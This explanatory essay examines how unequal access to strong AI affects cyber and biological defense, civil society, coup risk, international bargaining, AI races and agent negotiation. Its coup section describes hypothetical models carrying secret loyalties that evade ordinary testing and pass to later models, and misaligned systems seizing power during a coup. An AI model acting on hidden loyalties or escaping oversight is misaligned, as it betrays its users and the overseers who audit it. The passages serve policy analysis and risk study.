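ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE. The program brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital IT staff to build tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One team is building a digital twin of a hospital for testing. This work is close to what Ee and Kraprayoon mean by translation, but they report no results from it yet.

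Public evidence does not show how many rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities have received AI security tools under the June 2026 executive order. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to fund open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities because the order is only a first step. CSIS also reports that the strongest results for AI defense still come from pilots and controlled settings.

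The AI companies have promised more money than UPGRADE has. OpenAI has promised $1 billion for frontline defenders, 25 times as much as UPGRADE, but much of it is subsidized access to its own products, which may cost the company less than the stated value. It is too early to judge the results.

In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Split evenly, that would be about $51,000 for each of the 680 projects that had received its reports by November. Its earlier $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations would be about $5,900 per project. The credits pay for model use, which is already the fastest part of the process, while the much smaller donations can pay people to review and repair code.

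In Europe, ENISA (2026) recommends moving resources from discovering flaws to deciding which ones matter and fixing them. The European Commission plans guidance, partnerships and a campaign to secure critical open-source software, with ENISA's support. These plans address the right bottleneck, but guidance won't help much if a maintainer lacks paid hours.

### How is biological defense different?

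Turning a discovery into protection takes much more physical work in biology than in software. A model might help design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it, keep it cold and give it to patients. Every dose also costs money, whereas a finished software patch can be copied for almost nothing. A poor country could therefore have full access to the best model and still wait years for protection.

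Ee and Kraprayoon give an example from the pandemic. China's strict controls largely kept Covid-19 out for two years, which gave the country time to build immunity. But its vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA ones, and too few elderly people took them, so a devastating wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

Murphy and Stone point out that an attacker needs only a laptop for a cyberattack but a laboratory to make a new biological weapon. Cheap AI labor therefore removes a smaller part of the cost of a biological attack. If skilled labor made up half that cost and AI made the labor 95% cheaper, the total would fall by a little under half. The remaining cost offers limited reassurance, because someone who wants to kill many people isn't looking for a profit, so the break-even calculation for the dental clinic doesn't apply.

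Safeguards can hinder legitimate biologists much as they hinder security researchers. Suppose a public-health laboratory finds an unfamiliar mutation in a virus and asks a model whether the mutation could help the virus spread or escape a vaccine. Someone trying to make a virus more dangerous might ask nearly the same question, and a filter that can't distinguish the two requests has to block both or allow both. Much of the laboratory's other work, such as translating reports or looking for trends in case numbers, shouldn't trigger the filter, so an ordinary public model may be enough for that work.

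Vetted access could let the laboratory ask sensitive questions about viruses, but Glasswing and Daybreak are cybersecurity programs, and qualifying for one of them would not establish a right to ask those questions. If a developer used similar requirements for biology, it would probably ask for proof of identity, secure computers, records of use and an institution it could check. A national institute in a rich country could easily meet these requirements, but a district laboratory in Malawi might see the first cases of an outbreak and still be turned down because its staff share one computer. It is not publicly known whether public-health laboratories in poorer countries have such access.

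A trusted regional laboratory could hold the access and handle requests for smaller ones. It would have to answer quickly, because a week's delay matters a great deal when cases double every few days. Ee and Kraprayoon note that AI developers already track dangerous biological capabilities in their safety policies, so restrictions may well tighten as models improve. Laboratories would be easier to approve before an outbreak than during one.

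### Can others defend weak organizations for them?

A clinic may not need access to a strong model, because its software makers and a hired security company can use one on its behalf. Murphy and Stone accept part of this argument. When leading companies fix their products, customers that lag behind in technology benefit once the patches arrive, and cloud software suppliers can install patches without waiting for the customer. Microsoft has also extended free Windows 10 updates to October 2027, which helps organizations that cannot yet replace their old computers.

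Since August, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model has scanned code for users of Claude Security, and Anthropic is building the model into other companies' defensive products. Users get the results but cannot instruct the model directly. This reduces the risk of misuse, and defenders such as hospitals don't have to learn to operate the model.

But software makers don't always fix old products, and some fixes never reach the products that need them. In 2014, after researchers revealed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, owners of industrial controllers and firewalls had to wait for each manufacturer to add the fix to its own software. This took weeks, and where the manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never came. In November 2026, SonicWall told customers with an older generation of firewalls to replace them immediately. A small organization needs money to do that,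 even if it has a better tool for finding bugs.

A managed security service watches its customers' networks and responds to attacks. Ee and Kraprayoon see such services as a way to reach many organizations at once. A service can spread the cost of an expert over dozens of customers, and it may qualify for a restricted model even when none of them would. But an attacker who breaks into a shared supplier can reach its customers. A flaw in Optimizely, a service for testing changes to websites, recently let an attacker plant malicious code on the sites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and CNN.

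Suppose that each of 500 clinics has a 4% chance of a break-in each year, so about 20 suffer one. A shared service cuts each clinic's chance to 1%, which means about five break-ins a year, but the service has a 1% chance of a break-in of its own that exposes all 500. The average still falls from 20 clinics a year to about ten. The clinics do much better in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year they all have an emergency at once. The service is still worth having, but a health ministry should limit what the service can reach and probably shouldn't put every clinic with the same provider.

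ENISA says that small and medium-sized businesses may need access to the latest models as well as guidance. Model access makes little sense for a clinic that buys all its software and has no IT staff. The clinic would get more from automatic updates, safe default settings and someone to call. Access could help more at a local software company with six programmers. If 40 clinics run the company's appointment system and nobody else will search the code for flaws, giving the programmers a strong model and paying someone to help them check its reports could protect all 40.

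## Would civil society get enough help to check governments and companies?

Civil society here means journalists, rights groups, election monitors, public-interest lawyers and independent researchers. If they are to check the people who control AI, they need AI help of their own. A newspaper can't rely on a ministry to investigate itself in the way a clinic can rely on its software supplier for defence. Ordinary public models already meet much of this need, but they are of little use for examining a model that outsiders can't access or a government decision whose records are secret.

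### Protection and scrutiny

Civil society groups need protection because governments and criminals try to read their messages and identify their sources. A criminal gives up when an attack costs more than it is likely to earn, but a government trying to find out who leaked to a newspaper may be willing to spend more than the newspaper's annual budget. AI mainly changes how many people such a government can afford to watch. With $10 million a year, it can target 50 people at $200,000 each, probably the best-known editors and activists, or 1,000 people at $10,000 each, including translators and interns.

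Scrutinizing governments and companies takes more varied work. If a court ordered a ministry to release 200,000 pages of contracts, and 20 of those pages showed fraud, five reporters who each read 300 pages a day would need 133 working days to read them all. At 700 tokens a page, GLM-5.2 could read everything for about $200 at Z.ai's price, and Mythos Preview could for $3,500. If the model caught 95% of the fraudulent pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the reporters would have about 2,000 pages to check, and would find 19 of the 20 in less than two days. An open-weight model half a year behind the frontier is probably good enough for this, and a newspaper could run it privately if the records were confidential.

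Auditing a model can also be cheap. Suppose a researcher suspects that a city's AI system approves 50% of one group's benefit claims but 45% of otherwise identical claims from another group. Testing about 1,560 claims per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Getting permission is harder, because the city may not let outsiders query the system, and a developer may close a researcher's account for asking questions that a safety test requires.

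A weaker model is a handicap in a lawsuit because the opponent has AI too. A company that used to spend months drafting motions might file them in days, and a rights group with two lawyers would need comparable help to answer on time. For public deliberation, such as summarizing 40,000 comments on a proposed law, letting participants trace each point in the summary back to the comments behind it matters more than having a slightly better model.

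*How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, offers hope that activists can use AI to compete with dictators on more equal terms. They probably can in work that used to require a large staff. But dictators can use AI too, and they usually have more money. Groups that investigate AI developers face another problem if they use those developers' models, because a developer may be able to see their queries and cut off their access. These groups would be wise to keep a rival developer's model or an open-weight one available.

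### What help is on offer?

Nonprofits can seek a share of OpenAI's $1 billion for frontline defenders, though its announcement sets no separate amount for them. They can apply through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but applying doesn't guarantee funding or model access.

Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Daybreak access, so a freelance reporter could apply. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. But the last criterion favors people whose work protects many others, such as software maintainers.

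OpenAI has arranged more practical help for public bodies. After attacks on water systems, it offered US states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, with technical assistance. It is also running a training pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares cyber threat information among state and local agencies. Its announcement describes no similar arrangement for newsrooms or rights groups.

Journalists and activists can also turn to specialist helplines, such as the Digital Security Helpline run by Access Now, a digital rights organization. In August 2026, Access Now announced a partnership with Vita Activa that adds mental health support (Barrueto, 2026, *New partnership combines digital safety and mental health support*). An activist who learns that the police have been reading her messages may need emotional support as well as technical help.

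There is no public evidence that any rights group, news organization or election monitor has a restricted cyber model. The nonprofits that Anthropic mentioned when it expanded Glasswing in June maintain widely used code, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI*. A *Financial Times* list of new participants, cited by Mint, includes Okta, Samsung, Euroclear, Swift and NATO but no watchdog. These lists are incomplete. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026), so some could be civil society groups.

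OpenAI mentions law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users but doesn't say which tier they have. Police forces may therefore have better tools for studying attacks on phones than the groups that investigate police surveillance.

Anthropic's emphasis on attacks that could affect 100 million people puts a newspaper with 60 employees at a disadvantage. An attack on the newspaper might expose one source and discourage hundreds of others, but counting affected users would leave out most of that harm. Anthropic's plans may still help some independent auditors. Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* lists safety-testing organizations among the groups Anthropic wants to give access to next.

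Most reporters would gain more from security keys and prompt phone updates than from Mythos 5. Laboratories that examine phones for spyware would benefit more from the model, because they have to take malicious code apart and ordinary models may refuse to help. Giving vetted access to a few such laboratories and helplines could protect thousands of reporters without requiring every newsroom to qualify.

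### The unpublished testing framework

Even the best model cannot analyze records that a government withholds. On September 9, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), two advocacy groups, wrote to President Trump with 26 other organizations, asking him to publish the framework his administration uses to test frontier models before release. They accepted that parts might have to stay confidential, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

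The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had shown the framework to a select group of technology companies and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. The groups worried that this would entrench the largest developers and leave Congress writing AI laws without knowing what the government was already doing.

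Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The nonprofit told the court that the records' value was "measured in weeks", partly because Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections for Gold Eagle, a related government program. It also submitted a statement from Tech Policy Press, a news outlet that had to rely on press reports and official statements to work out how the reviews operated.

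The government replied on October 30, twelve weeks after the request. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government withheld them despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The framework is seven pages long. The government claims releasing it could endanger national security and reveal confidential advice. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those claims.

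Part of the government's case is reasonable. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports the White House's argument that national security tests may contain classified information. A detailed description of a hacking test could also help a hostile state. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result. The government says it cannot separate any releasable information from the rest, and outsiders cannot check this.

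The government's index of the withheld records lists 28 messages to AI developers identifying "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release. This supports earlier reports that officials were deciding who got early access. The government also says it drew the partners from developers' confidential customer lists, so the companies may have proposed the names. The index does not show how often officials rejected a name, which a watchdog would need to know to detect favoritism.

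Official test results can also become harder to get. In June, officials told CAISI, the US government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI was publishing again by July, at least about Chinese models, but voters and reporters have more reason to want independent results on the American models their own government uses than on Chinese ones.

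### Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

Hidden decisions about access would be more dangerous if AI could replace the people who now restrain their leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policy. They argue that AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking could let a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company seize power with very few accomplices.

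Suppose a plot fails if anyone involved refuses or reports it, and each person independently has a 5% chance of doing so. A plot that needs 30 people has a 21% chance of getting past them all (0.95³⁰), while one that needs three has an 86% chance. In practice, officers watch what others do, so their choices aren't independent, but there are still fewer chances to stop a plot that needs fewer people.

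Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. A president might automate parts of the army and civil service for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, and have the systems obey the president rather than the law. If the president then ordered the systems to close parliament, no soldier would be in a position to refuse.

An AI company's leaders could also build secret loyalties into their models. Such a model would work normally for the ministries and armed forces that bought it until those leaders needed its loyalty. If it also helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Ordinary tests might miss the loyalty for the same reason they could miss a weakness triggered by one ministry's name.

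A small group with exclusive access to a superhuman model could run many copies of it to plan strategy, influence officials, break into computers and design weapons without recruiting human specialists. The group might build up power for months before doing anything that looked like a coup. Courts, rival companies and newspapers would have only weaker models to help them notice or resist the group.

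All of this could happen with AI that is aligned with its users. A system that obeys a president is more useful for seizing power illegally than one that might disobey, unless its designers have made it refuse illegal orders. Whether alignment protects democracy therefore depends on whom the system treats as legitimate overseers and what it does when they break the law.

Davidson and his coauthors want developers to forbid their models from assisting coups, check them for secret loyalties, and secure them against insiders who might change how the models behave. They also want developers to share powerful capabilities with several parties, so that no small group has them alone. A legislature's lawyers could then use a model as capable as the president's to look for loopholes in a contract for military AI. They want governments to set rules for lawful use, strengthen oversight of AI developers,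 and buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier.

These safeguards are weakest when the government is the danger. A company can refuse to build a system that obeys only the president, but the president can threaten its business. Protect Democracy accuses the Trump administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how it could use their technology. Several suppliers would be harder to pressure than one, unless they all depended on the same officials for permission to release their models.

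There are also serious reasons to doubt that the scenario is feasible. Today's armies consist overwhelmingly of people, who could refuse to carry out even a brilliant plan. Judges, regional governments and striking workers could resist even after a group took the capital. Competition also makes exclusive access hard to keep, since open models were only about half a year behind the strongest public ones in 2026. But a six-month lead might be enough if AI were improving very quickly, and developers have stronger models internally than the public does. The danger seems low with current systems and would rise as governments automated their armies and ministries.

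Plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because humans would have difficulty supervising them during the attempt. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but reckless ones might go ahead anyway, and even a failed coup could then leave AI systems beyond anyone's control.

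### Which kinds of help favor scrutiny over abuse?

Wider access also helps people who would misuse AI. A propagandist could use it to publish 10,000 false claims in a day. If a fact-checker needed half an hour for each, checking them all would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Using the same model would speed up the fact-checker, but somebody would still have to confirm the evidence, a step the propagandist can skip.

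The table compares some kinds of help. The access rules in the last column are suggestions.

| Help | Use for scrutiny | Possible abuse | Reasonable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching records the government has released | Finding fraud in public contracts | Quoting records out of context | Open to everyone |
| Securing one's own accounts | Protecting sources | Hiding a criminal group's messages | Open to everyone |
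| Taking spyware apart | Proving that police hacked a reporter | Copying the spyware | Vetted laboratories and helplines |
| Testing a model's safeguards | Checking a developer's claims | Learning to get around them | Vetted researchers whose accounts are protected |
| Combining scattered personal data | Tracing a company's hidden owner | Finding an informer's home | Limits on searches about private individuals |
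| Writing tailored messages in bulk | Campaigning for a law | Deceiving voters | Limits on volume and impersonation |

AI help is most useful for scrutiny when other people can check the results. A reporter who accuses a minister of fraud can publish the contracts, and readers can reject the claim if the documents don't support it. Help with finding or persuading individuals is riskier, because the victims may never learn that someone used AI against them. The same skill that traces a minister's hidden company could help a militia find out who informed on it.

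AI developers can refuse to help anyone design a pathogen or attack a power station. This keeps violent groups from getting that help and barely weakens scrutiny of governments and companies, because rights groups have little need for such help. Spyware analysis and safety testing are harder to separate from abuse, so somebody has to decide who qualifies for help with them.

Governments should not decide alone which applicants get help, because they could exclude their critics. A developer could accept recommendations from universities, press associations and established helplines in several countries, and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. The developer would still have to check applicants' identities, since a spy agency could pose as a newsroom.

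## Does unequal AI help make international agreement harder?

Unequal AI help makes agreement harder when one side expects to fall behind quickly, because the side pulling ahead cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. A large, stable lead is less of a problem and may even let the leader be more careful. But a government with weaker AI may refuse a fair treaty because it cannot tell that the treaty is fair.

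### Why a state that expects to weaken may act early

Conflict destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a peaceful deal that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach it. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and a motive to mislead each other about it. Or they may be unable to commit to the deal, because no authority above states can enforce it.

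To see how the commitment problem works, suppose two states divide something worth one unit in each of ten periods. Either can start a conflict, such as a war or a campaign of sabotage, and the winner takes everything that remains. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but its rival's better AI will cut that to 0.2 after the first period. Conflict reduces the declining state's payoff by 0.1 units.

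If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.1, or 4.9. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole first period today, worth 1. Fighting over the remaining nine periods would then be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 0.1, or 1.7, and the stronger rival has no reason to leave it more than that. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + 1.7, or 2.7. An equal split of all ten periods would give it 5, and the rival might sincerely offer one, but the rival would gain by breaking the agreement from the second period on.

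Waiting yields 2.7 if the rising state can dictate terms. If that state also lost 0.1 from conflict and the declining state were the better bargainer, waiting could yield 2.9, which is still far too little.

The declining state in this example acts because of the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon stresses that it need not fear a future attack. Neither state misunderstands the other or wants conflict for its own sake.

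The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding conflict. If the declining state's chance fell by 0.05 a period, it would still reach 0.2 after six periods. But waiting would be worth up to 4.95 (1 + 0.45 × 9 − 0.1), slightly more than fighting, so a generous concession in the first period would keep the peace.

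Making conflict more damaging does not always deter it. In the original example, the declining state prefers to wait only if conflict would do it more than 4 units of damage, or 40% of everything at stake. Below that threshold, greater damage makes fighting now less attractive, but it also makes the state less able to resist later, when the rival can then demand more. Nuclear war would surely exceed the threshold, but sabotage, theft of model weights and trade embargoes probably would not, so they are more likely responses to a widening AI gap between nuclear powers.

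The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. That risk depends on AI shifting power very fast. A lead of about half a year in public models has not visibly done this, though it might if AI systems took over most AI research and the leader's advantage began to compound.

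The argument has some historical support. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear may have made Germany more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

### Terms that change the balance

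An agreement can weaken one of its parties. In 1939, Stalin demanded a few small islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A state that is behind in AI could object for the same reason to a treaty that required it to close its largest data center, since it would have less to bargain with in later negotiations.

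Powell's analysis suggests phasing in concessions that shift the balance of power, because the parties can keep adjusting the deal without fighting when each step changes the balance only slightly. For example, a country would find it easier to shut down a tenth of its computing capacity each year, with matching steps by the other side, than to shut it all down at once.

The rising state could also limit its own gains. If it kept its rival's chance of winning at 0.45 or higher, it could keep the peace and avoid its own losses from a conflict. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too. The rising state could share AI for the same purpose.

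Secrecy makes any of these deals harder to strike. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, but it could not prove its strength without revealing its plans, and Russia refused to compromise. AI capabilities may be easier to hide than an army. A developer can keep its strongest model internal, and when even AISI loses early access to new models, other foreign governments have little information beyond rumor.

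### When does a wider gap make a race safer?

Researchers use race models to study a related danger, that competitors neglect safety to finish first. The models give different results on whether a wide gap between competitors helps, mostly because they use different assumptions about the competitor that is behind.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

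When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader applies a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the safety level is 0.6. A rival that lets the leader win has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.3, so it would gain nothing by trying. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would have a reason to lower its safety and overtake the leader.

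| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In this version, a wider lead always reduces the danger, up to the point where the leader is fully safe. More teams usually increase the danger, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer together. With maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

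The laggard in that race can cause a disaster only by winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide whether to deploy it before they know how to limit its risks. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is fairly close may risk deploying an unsafe version because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so helping it could make everyone safer.

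*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which luck also affects who wins, so the better performer usually wins but not always. A race is more "decisive" when a small lead gives a large advantage, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Under the paper's formula, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and a 98% chance if it is 20.

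The effect of secrecy depends on how unequal states' AI capabilities are. If states learn each other's capabilities and find that they are far apart, they may feel less pressure to rush, but if they find that they are close, they may cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness reduces risk on balance unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that the leader is very likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues were more pessimistic about sharing information, but in their model the leading team is certain to win.

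| Model | A wider gap lowers danger when | A wider gap raises danger when |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone knows the gap and only the winner can cause a disaster | It does not |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much hope | Enmity is high and the laggard could still win by taking risks |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Both sides know that they are far apart | Not the focus, though rivals who learn that they are close cut corners |

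Some experimental evidence supports the concern about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because a game cannot reproduce the caution of a government that would have to live with a real disaster, or the pressure from its generals.

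Fear of a shared disaster may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which a large enough prize keeps rivals racing however bad the catastrophe would be. RAND's modeling of the competition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, also suggests that incentives will keep favoring speed. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A leader and a laggard may weigh the prize differently, so evidence that one would stop does not show that the other would.

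### The case for a single leader

If wide gaps can reduce danger, perhaps the best AI should stay with one state or a small group of allies. A secure leader could spend months testing a system without worrying that someone else would finish first. A small group would also reach agreement more easily. If each party independently had a 90% chance of consenting to a safety rule, the chance that all would consent would be 81% with two parties and 35% with ten.

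*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes those who would sacrifice safety rules to win the AI race, and traces part of their case to an older argument about war by the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He held that a clear preponderance of power prevents conflict, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to start a war. In the bargaining example, the danger comes before the leader has become dominant. Once the shift is complete, in the second period, the declining state has only a 0.2 chance of winning and accepts whatever terms it gets, which is consistent with Organski's view.

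Estimates of how much caution a lead allows depend on how the lead is measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the leader could pause and stay ahead. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale and the follower is at 40, which the leader passed six months ago. If the leader pauses, a follower that gains 5 points a month would take a year to catch up. If the follower also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month by copying or stealing what the leader knows, it would take about eight months. The leader could pause for more than six months in this example, but a faster follower would leave it much less time.

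A lead also produces the caution that the models predict only if the leader knows it is ahead. During the Second World War, the United States was ahead of Germany in developing the atomic bomb, but it pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some unease lasted until after the first test. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

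Even a leader that feels secure may use its lead for something other than safety, such as military advantage or market share. States that expect a rival to dominate them have a strong reason to prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a state that tries to secure a lead may end up in a closer contest than before. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

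The number of parties may not stay small either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Few of them could compete at the frontier, but a leader trying to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems would have to persuade or police many governments besides its closest rival's. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by experts who consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and propose alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. A cartel needs few members to start, but states outside it would have the same worry about later promises as the declining state in the example.

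### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that the threat of sabotage by lagging states could be a source of stability. A state that tries to gain overwhelming AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those fail, with strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If the threat deters every state from trying, the sabotage never has to be carried out.

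In the bargaining example, the threat is meant to prevent the sudden fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If the declining state could reliably stop the one project that endangered it, it would not need an all-out conflict, and the leader would have a reason to accept limits in exchange for being left alone.

Critics doubt that the analogy with nuclear weapons holds. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but it is unclear which AI project counts as a bid for dominance, or whether rivals would notice it in time. If a government had a 10% chance each year of mistaking a rival's project for such a bid and attacking it, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in five years would be 41%. Sabotage may also fail if the developer has copies of its model elsewhere, and the victim might retaliate against something other than a data center.

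Unequal AI help could also make it harder to deter a leader by threatening sabotage. The same models that find flaws in a bank's software can find them in a data center's, so a leader would probably use its best AI to protect its project. A laggard that could disable the project this year might be unable to do so next year. It would have to choose between striking early and losing the threat, as a declining state does on a larger scale. This kind of deterrence seems most stable when both sides remain vulnerable, but leaders have little reason to stay vulnerable voluntarily.

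### What happens when one negotiator has the better AI?

States may also use AI to bargain. No public experiment has compared diplomats using stronger and weaker AI, but two studies have made a similar comparison with buyers and sellers.

*Project Deal* (2026) recruited 69 Anthropic employees to trade their own belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how their agent should negotiate. AI agents then negotiated for them without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

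In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, with no human participants, haggle over real products such as electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, they compared negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with negotiations in which GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced one copy.

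| | Project Deal | The Automated but Risky Game |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent sells | Gets $2.68 less for the same item | Gets 7–14% less |
| Weaker agent buys | Pays $2.45 more for the same item | Pays 1–2% more |
| Did the user notice? | No clear sign | Not tested |

The price differences between Opus and Haiku users in Project Deal were roughly 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

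People with the weaker agent did not seem to realize that they were worse off. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals made by Haiku were rated 4.06 on average and deals made by Opus 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had used, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. That split could be due to chance, but it is also compatible with as many as three quarters of people preferring the better agent. The experiment therefore shows that the disadvantage was hard to notice, but does not rule out that some people noticed it.

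Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for sellers' initial asking prices. If that holds more widely, a negotiator cannot make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. All the volunteers worked for Anthropic, which sells both models and benefits if customers pay for the better one.

The weaker agents in the other study made mistakes that would worry a foreign ministry. As a buyer, the smallest Qwen model agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of negotiations, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Zhu and colleagues had told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when the seller asked. Some then paid more than the list price because the seller had raised its price to match their budget.

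### From used bicycles to treaties

These percentages do not carry over to diplomacy. A government would not let an AI agent sign a treaty without review. Officials spend months on a text, lawyers and allies read it, and a parliament may have to approve it. Haggling over a bicycle also divides a fixed sum, whereas treaty negotiators trade across many issues, and a capable AI adviser might find terms that leave both sides better off. A weaker state could then gain from its counterpart's better AI, even if it got the smaller share of the improvement.

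The difficulty of noticing a bad deal seems more likely to carry over to treaties. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't see that a better agent would have got $65, and a ministry likewise sees only the treaty it negotiated. The ministry may have an even harder time, because a limit on AI training, unlike a bicycle, has no market price.

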